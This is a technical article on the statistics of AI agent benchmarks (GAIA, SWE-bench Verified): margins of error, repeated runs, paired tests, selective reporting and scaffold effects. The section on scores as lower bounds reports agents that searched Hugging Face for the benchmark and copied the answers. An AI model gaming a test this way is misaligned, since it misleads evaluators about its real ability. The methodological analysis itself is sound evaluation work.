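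An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain *p* in about 95% of samples. In practice, evaluators put the observed score in place of *p*. For GAIA and SWE-bench Verified this gives:

| Score | Tasks | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | GAIA validation set, 165 | 3.4 | ±6.6 |
| 40% | GAIA validation set, Level 3 only, 26 | 9.6 | ±18.8 |
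| 93% | GAIA test set, 301 | 1.5 | ±2.9 |
| 80% | SWE-bench Verified, 500 | 1.8 | ±3.5 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. An agent that scores 40% on GAIA's 26 hardest validation questions could have a true success rate anywhere from 21% to 59%.

Even that interval may be too narrow. The calculation assumes that scores from repeated samples would follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this method works for benchmarks with thousands of tasks but underestimates the uncertainty on small ones. For example, if an agent answered all 26 questions correctly, the formula would give a margin of error of zero.

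GAIA and SWE-bench are also not random samples of tasks. SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 popular Python projects, so the margin of error on a score covers other tasks of that kind but not, for example, work on a bank's private Java code.

### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the agent's chance of passing task *i* on any one attempt. The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) in the standard error then splits into two parts:

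*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of the *p<sub>i</sub>* + mean of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)

The variance of the *p<sub>i</sub>* reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent, and the mean of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) reflects chance within each run. They sum to *p*(1 − *p*) because the variance is the mean of *p<sub>i</sub>*² minus *p*², and the mean of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) is *p* minus the mean of *p<sub>i</sub>*².

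Two hypothetical agents both have a true success rate of 50% on 500 tasks. One passes the same 250 tasks on every run, so it always scores exactly 50%. The other has an even chance of passing each task, so its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Their standard errors after a single run are the same, but rerunning the benchmark reduces the uncertainty only for the second agent.

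If the agent attempts every task *K* times, the run-to-run part of the variance is divided by *K*, and the part due to the choice of tasks does not change. Miller gives an example in which the success probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Differences between tasks then account for a third of the variance and run-to-run chance for two thirds. Going from one run per task to two removes a third of the total variance, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

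In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the variance between questions and between runs on GAIA by running every validation question 64 times. They scored answers with a model instead of GAIA's official scorer. GPT-5 with web search averaged 44.2% on the 26 Level 3 questions, and differences between questions made up 63% of the variance. The margin of error would have been about 19 percentage points with one run and was still 16 after 64 runs, giving an interval from 28% to 60%.

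Repeating a question doesn't show how the agent would do on other questions, so Miller warns against counting repeated runs as independent results. Treating those 64 runs of 26 questions as 1,664 independent results would give a margin of only 2.4 points. Mustahsan and colleagues include a formula that makes this mistake among their recommendations, but the intervals they report are too wide to have come from it.

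One paper proposes measuring consistency by the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks. On GAIA Level 3 it was 0.63 for GPT-5 and 0.30 for GPT-4o, and the paper concludes that GPT-5 is more consistent. But the measure is a ratio, so it can be higher for a model whose score varies more from run to run. The paper's figures imply that GPT-5's score had a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs, against about 4 for GPT-4o, which had less room to vary because it got only 6.6% of the questions right.

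Other studies also find that a single agent's score varies more with the choice of tasks than from run to run. In Pigott's test of 100 large coding tasks, run five times each, the choice of tasks produced margins of 3.3 to 5.5 points, and run-to-run variation produced margins of 0.4 to 1.9. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analyses 16 models on 99 programming problems and calculates that unlimited reruns would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%.

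Uncertainty about the choice of tasks matters for SWE-bench because the larger question is nearly always how an agent would do on other tasks. Nobody needs it to fix SymPy's old bugs again. This uncertainty wouldn't matter if people cared only about the particular tasks in the benchmark, a case that Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares to a driving test whose questions the examiners have published.

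### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

With several runs of each task, evaluators can report pass@k (at least one success in *k* attempts) and pass^k (success in all *k*) alongside pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If an agent passes a task in *c* out of *m* runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

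The agent that fixed a billing bug in four of ten runs has a pass@1 of 40%. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. All three runs fail in 20 of them, so pass@3 is 100/120, or 83%. All three succeed in 4 of them, so pass^3 is 4/120, or 3%. Cubing the observed 40% would give 6%, which would be right if the agent's true success rate were known to be 40%. But ten runs only estimate that rate, and cubing an estimate gives too high a figure on average.

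A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. SWE-bench uses hidden tests to identify working patches, but a programmer with five different patches and no such tests has to choose between them.

### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

Most papers report pass@1 from one run per task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to test how far that figure can be trusted. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. The scaffolds were the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it.

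They also used two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. Three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures make 12 settings, and ten runs of each produced 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the mean score for each setting, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
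|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Within each setting, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its usual temperature. If a paper reports a gain of two or three points from one run of each agent, the gain may therefore be due to chance.

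Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation between runs. The standard deviation was the same or higher in all six pairs, though ten runs are too few to show that it rose. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process at the same time, and a tiny difference can change which token has the highest probability.

Temperature 0 also cut DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so changes the system under test. It can also turn run-to-run variation that averaging repeated runs would remove into larger differences between tasks, which remain after averaging.

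A pass@1 score does not show how consistently an agent solves the same tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. So it must have passed some tasks almost every time, others almost never, and a large group in between only some of the time. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

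The standard deviations also show how much repeated runs can narrow the margin around a score. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks means that the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) is about 0.11, which is half of DeepSWE-preview's total variance in R2E-Gym. Ten runs therefore narrow the margin around its score from 4.2 points to 3.1, so most of the margin remains. Reruns narrowed the margin less in the studies of single scores above.

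The exact figures won't carry over to the strongest current systems. All three models have openly available weights, and the best setting scored below 64%. If an agent passes 95% of tasks, its score can vary less between runs, and the standard deviation on Verified can't be much more than one point. Both scaffolds keep everything in one growing conversation, so the study can't show whether scores vary more when agents summarise their history or pass messages to one another.

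### How small differences grow

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token to find where each pair first differed. Runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent typically diverged at the fifth token at the model's usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0, which is still within the first 1% of the trajectory.

One example is a Django task that asks for a way to loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator` object. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and inserted the method correctly.

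The difference grows because the model's input at each step includes everything that came before. A different phrase can lead to a different search command, which returns different text, and the model chooses its next action based on that text. After a few steps, the model may have different information about the same bug in the two runs.

Runs that diverge early can still succeed. Nearly all runs diverge early, including pairs that both end in a correct patch, and an agent that tests its work can recover from a bad start. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce more variation because differences can build up over more steps, but they did not test this.

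### Comparing two agents

A fair comparison of two scores requires the same tasks, but scores with the same label can cover different ones. Epoch AI, for example, runs only 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. An agent that solves 400 of the 500 (80%) would score 82.6% on Epoch AI's version if it failed all 16 omitted tasks, and 79.3% if it solved them all.

Suppose a team adds a reviewer to its coding agent and runs both versions once on all 500 tasks:

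| | Old version passes | Old version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Version with reviewer passes** | 360 | 40 |
| **Version with reviewer fails** | 25 | 75 |

The version with the reviewer solves 400 tasks (80%) and the old one solves 385 (77%). If the team treated these as scores on two unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²), and the 3-point lead would have a margin of error of 5.1 points.

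But both versions attempted the same tasks, and their results matched on 435 of them. A paired analysis accounts for this by using the difference on each task, which is zero where the results match. The standard error falls to 1.6 points and the margin of error to 3.1, so the interval for the lead runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points.

McNemar's test uses only the 65 tasks on which the two versions disagree. If the reviewer made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either version, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

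χ² = (|40 − 25| − 1)²/(40 + 25) = 3.0

which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 8% of the time. The team has some evidence that the reviewer helps, but not enough to rule out luck.

More runs could settle it. Miller's formula gives the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none:

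*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K* + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*)/δ²

Here σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are each agent's average *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), *K* is the number of runs per task, and ω² measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task. If each version's score has a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, like Devstral-2's in nano-agent, then σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are both about 0.06. The variance of the task-by-task differences in the table is 0.129, and subtracting σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² leaves about 0.008 for ω².

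To detect a 3-point difference, the team would need about 1,130 tasks with one run per task, 600 with two runs or 420 with three. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so three runs of each version are enough. The margin of error would then be 1.9 points, so a lead that was still 3 points would be statistically significant at the usual level. The team should fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks significant raises the risk of a false positive.

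This example also shows why reruns help more with comparisons than with single scores. When two similar agents attempt the same tasks, differences in task difficulty largely cancel out, so most of the remaining noise is run-to-run chance. In an extreme case, Wang compared two versions of a model that had started from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training) and found that, on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from run-to-run chance was about six times the standard error from the choice of tasks.

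Smaller differences between agents take many more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point difference takes 36. Their formula leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so these run counts apply only to establishing which agent is better on these 500 tasks.

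An evaluator who can't run every task several times should first run each task once. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with typical variances, 400 attempts spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 attempts at 10 tasks. Extra runs can then go to the tasks where they are most informative. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose those tasks when the goal is to estimate how many tasks an agent passes with more than a given probability. After every attempt, the method updates its estimate of the agent's success rate on each task and uses these estimates to choose the next task. On 27 GAIA questions and a set of simulated household tasks, it needed 43–44% fewer attempts than running every task equally often.

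Leaderboards usually show only one run of each agent. Wang compared thousands of pairs of models and found that the standard error of the paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. As a rule of thumb, then, a gap of less than 3.5 points between two agents near 80% on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that one is better.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied McNemar's test to the top 30 entries on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, using results from July 2026. None of the 29 pairs of neighbouring entries differed significantly, and the typical gap was a single task. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks, though their results differed on 36 tasks. All of the top ten solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and none solved another 51, so only the other 164 tasks could distinguish between them.

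On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. The Verified leaderboard can also distinguish entries whose scores are further apart. Liu and colleagues could divide the top 30 into two or three groups, depending on the method. They caution that a non-significant result doesn't show that two agents are equally good.

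Testing many pairs of agents is likely to produce false positives. Thirty equally good agents form 435 pairs, and tests at the 5% level would show a significant difference in about 22 of them by chance. Liu and colleagues found 194 significant differences among the 435 pairs in the top 30, but only 41 after correcting for the number of tests. *evalci* (2026), a software tool for comparing models, applies such corrections to every pair it tests, so users can't run many comparisons and correct only for the ones they report.

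### Tasks from the same few projects

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent, but 231 of the 500 Verified tasks (46%) come from Django, according to a count by Yu and colleagues. Another 75 come from SymPy, while Flask has one task and seaborn has two. An agent that is good at navigating Django's code gains on almost half the benchmark at once.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for each pair of tasks from the same project:

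SE<sub>clustered</sub>² = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s̄*)(*s<sub>j</sub>* − *s̄*)

*s<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>j</sub>* are the results on two different tasks from one project, *s̄* is the overall score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The extra terms roughly cancel if results within a project are unrelated, but they increase the standard error if the agent tends to pass or fail a project's tasks together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

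SWE-bench Verified is sensitive to correlation between results within a project because so many of its tasks come from Django. If the average within-project correlation is ρ, the variance of the overall score grows by a factor of about 1 + 128ρ, given the project sizes. A correlation of just 0.02 would widen the margin of error at a score of 80% from 3.5 points to 6.6. The 0.02 is only an illustration, and any estimate of the true correlation would be rough because there are only 12 projects and their sizes differ so much.

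The wider margin applies to claims about bug-fixing in other projects. For claims about Django itself, the relevant sample is the 231 Django tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) uses Django's large share to set up a stricter test, building other kinds of coding tasks from one version of Django. The reasoning is that a model with a high Verified score should do well on these tasks if its skill carries over at all.

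### Reporting the best of many runs

If a developer runs an agent ten times and publishes the best score, that score will be on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the agent's mean, assuming scores are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is 2.3 points too high. In R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B's best run scored 5 points higher than its worst, so someone who reported the worst run as "before" and the best as "after" could claim a 5-point improvement without having changed anything.

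Picking the best attempt at each task distorts the score much more, because it turns pass@1 into pass@k. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, taking the best of five attempts at each task would raise the score from 34.4% to 52.9%. The figure is legitimate if the developer labels it as pass@5, or if the agent chooses among its attempts without seeing the hidden tests.

A team can also select a favorable result without intending to mislead, by submitting several versions of a scaffold and announcing the highest score. CustomGPT.ai's GAIA entry rose from 277 correct answers to 281 between versions 42 and 44. If a third of the variance in its score came from run-to-run chance, two runs of an unchanged system would typically differ by about four questions. The changes may have helped, but one result per version isn't enough to tell.

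The same effect applies across a leaderboard. Among many entries of similar quality, the one in first place is likely to have had a lucky run, and its score would probably fall if its developers ran it again. Liu and colleagues found five combinations of model and scaffold that developers had submitted to the Verified leaderboard more than once, with results that differed by 13 to 116 tasks. The largest gaps are too big for chance alone, so the developers had probably changed the scaffold as well.

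The simplest protection is to choose a version first, then run it again and publish the new result, whatever it is. A leaderboard can also require repeated runs. *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, requires at least five public attempts at each task.

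## Scaffold dependence: how one model gets different scores

Repeated runs narrow the uncertainty about one agent's score, but the result applies only to that agent. A score depends on the model *m*, the scaffold *c* and the budget *b* (the limit on steps, tokens or money), so it can be written S(*m*, *c*, *b*). "Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 62% on SWE-bench Verified" omits the scaffold and the budget. The same model scored 33% with a simpler scaffold and a tighter budget.

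### How the scaffold affects the result

The scaffold determines what the model can do. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the same three tools: a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor that could undo changes. On GAIA, the search tool matters most because an agent has to find a page before it can use it to answer.

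The scaffold also determines what stays in the model's context. When a conversation outgrew the context window, Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold deleted the oldest messages except the instructions, so an agent that found the cause of a bug early on might have to find it again later. They also ended each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Such limits can hurt a model that reads widely before editing more than one that edits early, because the first may run out of messages with no patch to submit.

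Some scaffolds make several attempts at a task and choose one to submit. This raises the single-submission score toward the model's pass@k, the rate at which at least one of k attempts succeeds. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best scaffolds often have separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. These prompts draw on knowledge of the benchmark that the model would otherwise have to work out.

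Scores also depend on how agents submit their work. In *ReCreate*, a study of automatic scaffold design, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents on SWE-bench often commit their changes (save them to the project's version history) before submitting. The submitted patch is then empty, and the task scores zero however good the repair was. Adding a check for an empty patch raised the pass rate by over 2%.

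Instructions about when to answer also affect scores. AssistantBench, a set of questions about everyday web research, instructs agents not to guess. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but withheld an answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. GAIA has no penalty for wrong answers, so a scaffold that instructs the model always to answer can raise its score but not lower it.

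Other score differences come from software faults. Kapoor and colleagues report that several scaffolds broke when OpenAI removed a setting from the interface for o3 and o4-mini. Scaffolds can also fail silently, which makes the model look weak. The model itself may also change, because some providers replace the version behind a given name without notice.

A model might also do better in the scaffold its developers trained it with, because it has learned to use those tools, but the 60,000 SWE-bench runs by Bjarnason and colleagues don't clearly show this. At the usual temperature, DeepSWE-preview beat the original Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points in R2E-Gym, where it had trained, and by 15 points in nano-agent, so the benefit of training carried over to a different scaffold. Devstral-2, by contrast, scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, and it isn't possible to tell why from the scores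 alone.

### When the scaffold does the work

A scaffold can do so much of the task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads pages of simulated trade records, removes duplicates and summary rows, retries after faults and submits a clean list. The original scaffold did all of this. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

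The grader was also flawed, because it checked the form of the list but not its contents. Zhang and colleagues gave the decisions back to the models and compared the lists with the true records. Scores for eight models then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Better grading alone would not have told the models apart, because they submitted identical lists under the old scaffold. The zeros may exaggerate the weakest models' failings, because the new set-up also required models to copy out the whole list, and a model can get that wrong after making every other decision correctly.

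GAIA and SWE-bench scaffolds leave much more of the work to the model, as shown by how widely scores vary between models in the same scaffold. But a SWE-bench pipeline that finds the relevant files, runs the tests and picks the best of several patches has done part of the repair, so its score fairly measures the whole product but overstates the model's own ability.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% and 62%

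Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' own scaffold, which did not use repeated attempts or prompts written for SWE-bench. The best public leaderboard entry known to use the same model scored 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues call these low and high elicitation, where elicitation means the effort put into getting a model to show its best performance.

The 29-point gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. Pimpale and colleagues didn't run the leaderboard entry, which may have used far more computing time on each task. It was also the best of many submissions, so luck and repeated tuning may have contributed to its score. The comparison shows how far apart two honest reports about one model can be, but it doesn't identify which differences caused the gap.

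The size of the gap also depends on how much work people have put into building scaffolds for a benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and users' ratings of models to forecast the best scores for January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified they predicted 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they predicted 55% and 66%. They suggest that the gap was smaller because far fewer people had tried to build good scaffolds for Cybench. The 87% forecast was somewhat too high, since the best score in OpenAI's February 2026 review was 80.9%.

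### The same models in two GAIA scaffolds

The Princeton team's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) allows a closer comparison because one group ran all the agents. In the first round, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. HAL has results on GAIA's 165 validation questions from two scaffolds: the HAL Generalist Agent, a general-purpose agent with a range of tools, and Open Deep Research, which is built for web research.

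Rows are comparable only if the reasoning setting matches, meaning how much text the model may write to itself before it acts. The top row in *GAIA Benchmark* is Claude Opus 4 on the high setting, with 64.85%. A much lower row has Opus 4 without that setting, at 30.30%. Comparing these two would mix the effect of the scaffold with the effect of extra reasoning. The proper comparison is between the two rows without the high setting, 57.58% and 30.30%, and the gap is still 27 points. Four other matched pairs look like this:

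| Model and reasoning setting | HAL Generalist Agent | Cost | Open Deep Research | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.24% | $122 | 35.76% | $114 |
| o4-mini, low | 58.18% | $73 | 47.88% | $81 |
| o4-mini, high | 54.55% | $59 | 55.76% | $185 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.36% | $5 | 28.48% | $13 |

On the high setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 10 points above o4-mini in the first scaffold and 20 points below it in the second. Each score comes from a single run, with a margin of error of roughly 7.5 points, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be chance. "High" means different things for the two models, since HAL gives Claude a fixed budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens and uses OpenAI's own setting for o4-mini. This affects how fair the comparison is within either scaffold, but it can't explain the reversal, because each model kept the same setting in both.

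Across all nine matched pairs, the gap between scaffolds ranges from 0.6 points for GPT-4.1 to 28.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on high, with a median of about 10. In a controlled experiment on GAIA, Starace also found gaps of up to 28 points within one model. But Starace cites a study of six models on safety benchmarks that found only small scaffold effects when the question format stayed the same.

Scaffolds with similar scores can also differ in cost and in performance by question level. On the high setting, o4-mini answered 92 questions correctly with Open Deep Research and 90 with the other scaffold, but the Open Deep Research run cost three times as much. It got five more Level 1 questions right and three fewer at the harder levels.

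More reasoning does not reliably raise scores. It lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues made. For o4-mini on GAIA, the direction of the effect depended on the scaffold. The high reasoning setting scored 4 points below the low setting in the HAL Generalist Agent, a difference small enough to be chance, and 8 points above it in Open Deep Research.

The table is not a reliable ranking of models. Claude Opus 4.1, the successor to Opus 4, appears with only one scaffold for each reasoning setting and scores 28.48% and 25.45%. It is hard to believe that it was less than half as capable as Opus 4. More likely, Opus 4.1 ran only in the scaffold that had also given Opus 4 its lower score, or something in the set-up failed.

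### A score as a lower bound

Because a better scaffold might always get more out of a model, evaluators usually read a score as a lower bound on its capability:

S(*m*, *c*, *b*) ≤ max<sub>*c*′</sub> S(*m*, *c*′, *b*)

The right-hand side is the score with the best possible scaffold on the same budget. Nobody can calculate it, because that would require trying every scaffold. But if a model really solved 60% of the tasks in one scaffold, its capability on those tasks is at least that high, apart from sampling error.

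According to Starace, METR treats its published time horizons as lower bounds. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolds for two of its models and put less effort into the others, so some of its bounds are probably closer to the models' real limits than others. For the same reason, comparing two lower bounds doesn't show which model is better. If one model can solve at least 60% of the tasks and another at least 50%, the second may still be better.

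A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if every pass is genuine. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched Hugging Face for the benchmark and looked up the answer. They also found that one scaffold for TAU-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, had leaked benchmark data to the agent. They noticed the leak only when they analysed the logs, after paying for the runs, and they excluded the scaffold's results. In both cases, the model's real ability could be below the score.

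Lenient grading has the same effect, because it counts faulty patches as passes. A scaffold that does the work itself makes the score misleading in a different way, because the passes are genuine but don't reflect the model's ability.

### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

Evaluators who want to compare models can run them all in the same simple scaffold. This is cheap and easy to repeat, and it rules out better scaffold engineering as the reason one model scores higher. But a shared scaffold can still favor some models over others. In HAL's GAIA results, whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o4-mini came out ahead depended on which of the two scaffolds was used. Even a minimal scaffold can favor some models, because models differ in how well they cope without help.

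Alternatively, evaluators can give each model the best scaffold anyone has found for it. Pimpale and colleagues do this in their high-elicitation forecast, which includes the top leaderboard entries. The resulting scores are closer to what the models can do, and to what customers will be able to buy. But, as they acknowledge, the scaffold almost always differs from one data point to the next, so a model may lead because it is better or because more people spent more time building scaffolds for it. Developers can also tune a scaffold to the benchmark's own tasks, which would raise the score without making the agent better at anything else.

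Automatic tuning might reduce this unfairness. In Hao and colleagues' method, a second agent reads the trajectories, works out why attempts failed and edits the scaffold's instructions, tools and memory. It does this on one set of tasks, and the final score comes from a separate set. An evaluator could give every model the same number of tuning rounds, but each model's score would then depend on how well the tuning agent understood that model. Tuning also costs money. Hao and colleagues report that producing a single agent with an earlier method, ADAS, cost about $500, even with only 20 sample tasks.

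The choice of scaffold depends on the claim. A common scaffold is the right design for comparing models under a given set of conditions. But a low score in a minimal scaffold is almost no evidence that a model can't do the task at all, so testing that claim requires a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance.

### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

A common reply is that absolute scores may depend on the scaffold, but the order of the models doesn't. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to support this. It reports that rankings stay stable under "scaffold-driven distribution shift" while predictions of absolute scores get worse. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, mostly from HAL and Terminal-Bench.

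Ndzomga's study aimed to save money by running fewer tasks. In the scaffold test, Ndzomga set aside every agent that used one particular scaffold and kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of the remaining agents had passed. Ndzomga then ranked the set-aside agents on these tasks alone and compared the order with their order on the full benchmark. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.926 on GAIA with about half the questions. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of Verified, it was 0.896 with about 21 tasks.

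Both rankings in each comparison come from the same agents in the same scaffold. They show that half of GAIA puts those agents in nearly the same order as all of GAIA, which is useful to anyone paying for the runs. They don't show that the best model in one scaffold will be the best in another. Ndzomga also argues that rankings are safer than scores because stretching or shifting all the scores leaves the order unchanged. That would hold if a scaffold changed every model's score in the same way, but on HAL, switching from the HAL Generalist Agent to Open Deep Research lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 28 points and raised o4-mini's by one.

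Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested the claim directly on nearly 30,000 HAL attempts. They estimated how much of the variation in results comes from lasting differences between models and how much from models suiting particular tasks or scaffolds. The reliability of a ranking of models is then

σ<sub>M</sub>² / (σ<sub>M</sub>² + σ<sub>IM</sub>²/*n<sub>i</sub>* + σ<sub>MA</sub>²/*n<sub>a</sub>* + σ<sub>e</sub>²/(*n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>a</sub>*))

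where *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tasks and *n<sub>a</sub>* the number of scaffolds. σ<sub>M</sub>² is the variance between models, σ<sub>IM</sub>² reflects models that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks, σ<sub>MA</sub>² does the same for particular scaffolds, and σ<sub>e</sub>² is everything left over. A reliability of 1 means a ranking free of error.

| Reliability of | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified Mini |
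|---|---|---|
| Ranking complete agents | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Ranking models | 0.318 | 0.543 |
| Ranking models, with unlimited tasks | 0.325 | 0.552 |

The first row is consistent with Ndzomga's finding, since both concern complete agents. As far as this source of error goes, a company choosing between two finished products can therefore trust the ranking much more than a researcher comparing the models inside them can. The value of 0.318 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.56 between the models' measured standing and the standing they would have if their scores were averaged over many scaffolds.

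Adding tasks hardly helps, because it shrinks only the terms divided by *n<sub>i</sub>* and leaves σ<sub>MA</sub>²/*n<sub>a</sub>* unchanged. Hardy and colleagues also found that, across the HAL data, success on an individual task probably depends more on how well the task suits the scaffold than on how well it suits the model. Two scaffolds can therefore solve different tasks and still get similar total scores.

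These estimates are rough. HAL has only two scaffolds for each benchmark. The counts of models and pairings imply that 13 of the 21 model configurations ran in both scaffolds on GAIA, but only 2 of 24 did on SWE-bench Verified Mini, so the SWE-bench figure depends heavily on statistical assumptions. Reliability also falls when the models are close in ability, so a group with wider differences would be easier to rank. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings changed among the four scaffolds supplied with TAU-bench, with one model's score moving by up to 0.267. But they used only 15 tasks, so a change of 0.267 means four tasks, and reruns of the same scaffold varied by a similar amount.

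Hardy and colleagues recommend testing models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. If they calculated their figures for the two scaffolds in the data, the formula implies that reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 13 scaffolds on GAIA and 5 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, even with unlimited tasks. Running GAIA once in each of 13 scaffolds would cost about $1,800 per model at Ndzomga's median price of $140 per run, and nearly $37,000 at the highest recorded price of $2,829.

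## Comparing multi-agent with single-agent scaffolds

A multi-agent design is one kind of scaffold, so a fair test of it has to change the design and nothing else. With *m* for the model and *b* for the budget, as before, the effect of adding agents is

S(*m*, *c*<sub>multi</sub>, *b*) − S(*m*, *c*<sub>single</sub>, *b*)

Kim and colleagues point out that existing comparisons use different prompts, tools or computing budgets for each architecture. Any of these differences can change a score more than the architecture does.

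### What a fair comparison holds fixed

GAIA scores depend heavily on tools. In *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com reports that its system scored 75.2% on the validation set with Google search and 58.8% with Bing. This 16.4-point gap is more than four times the 3.7 points the team gained by combining a single agent with a group of three.

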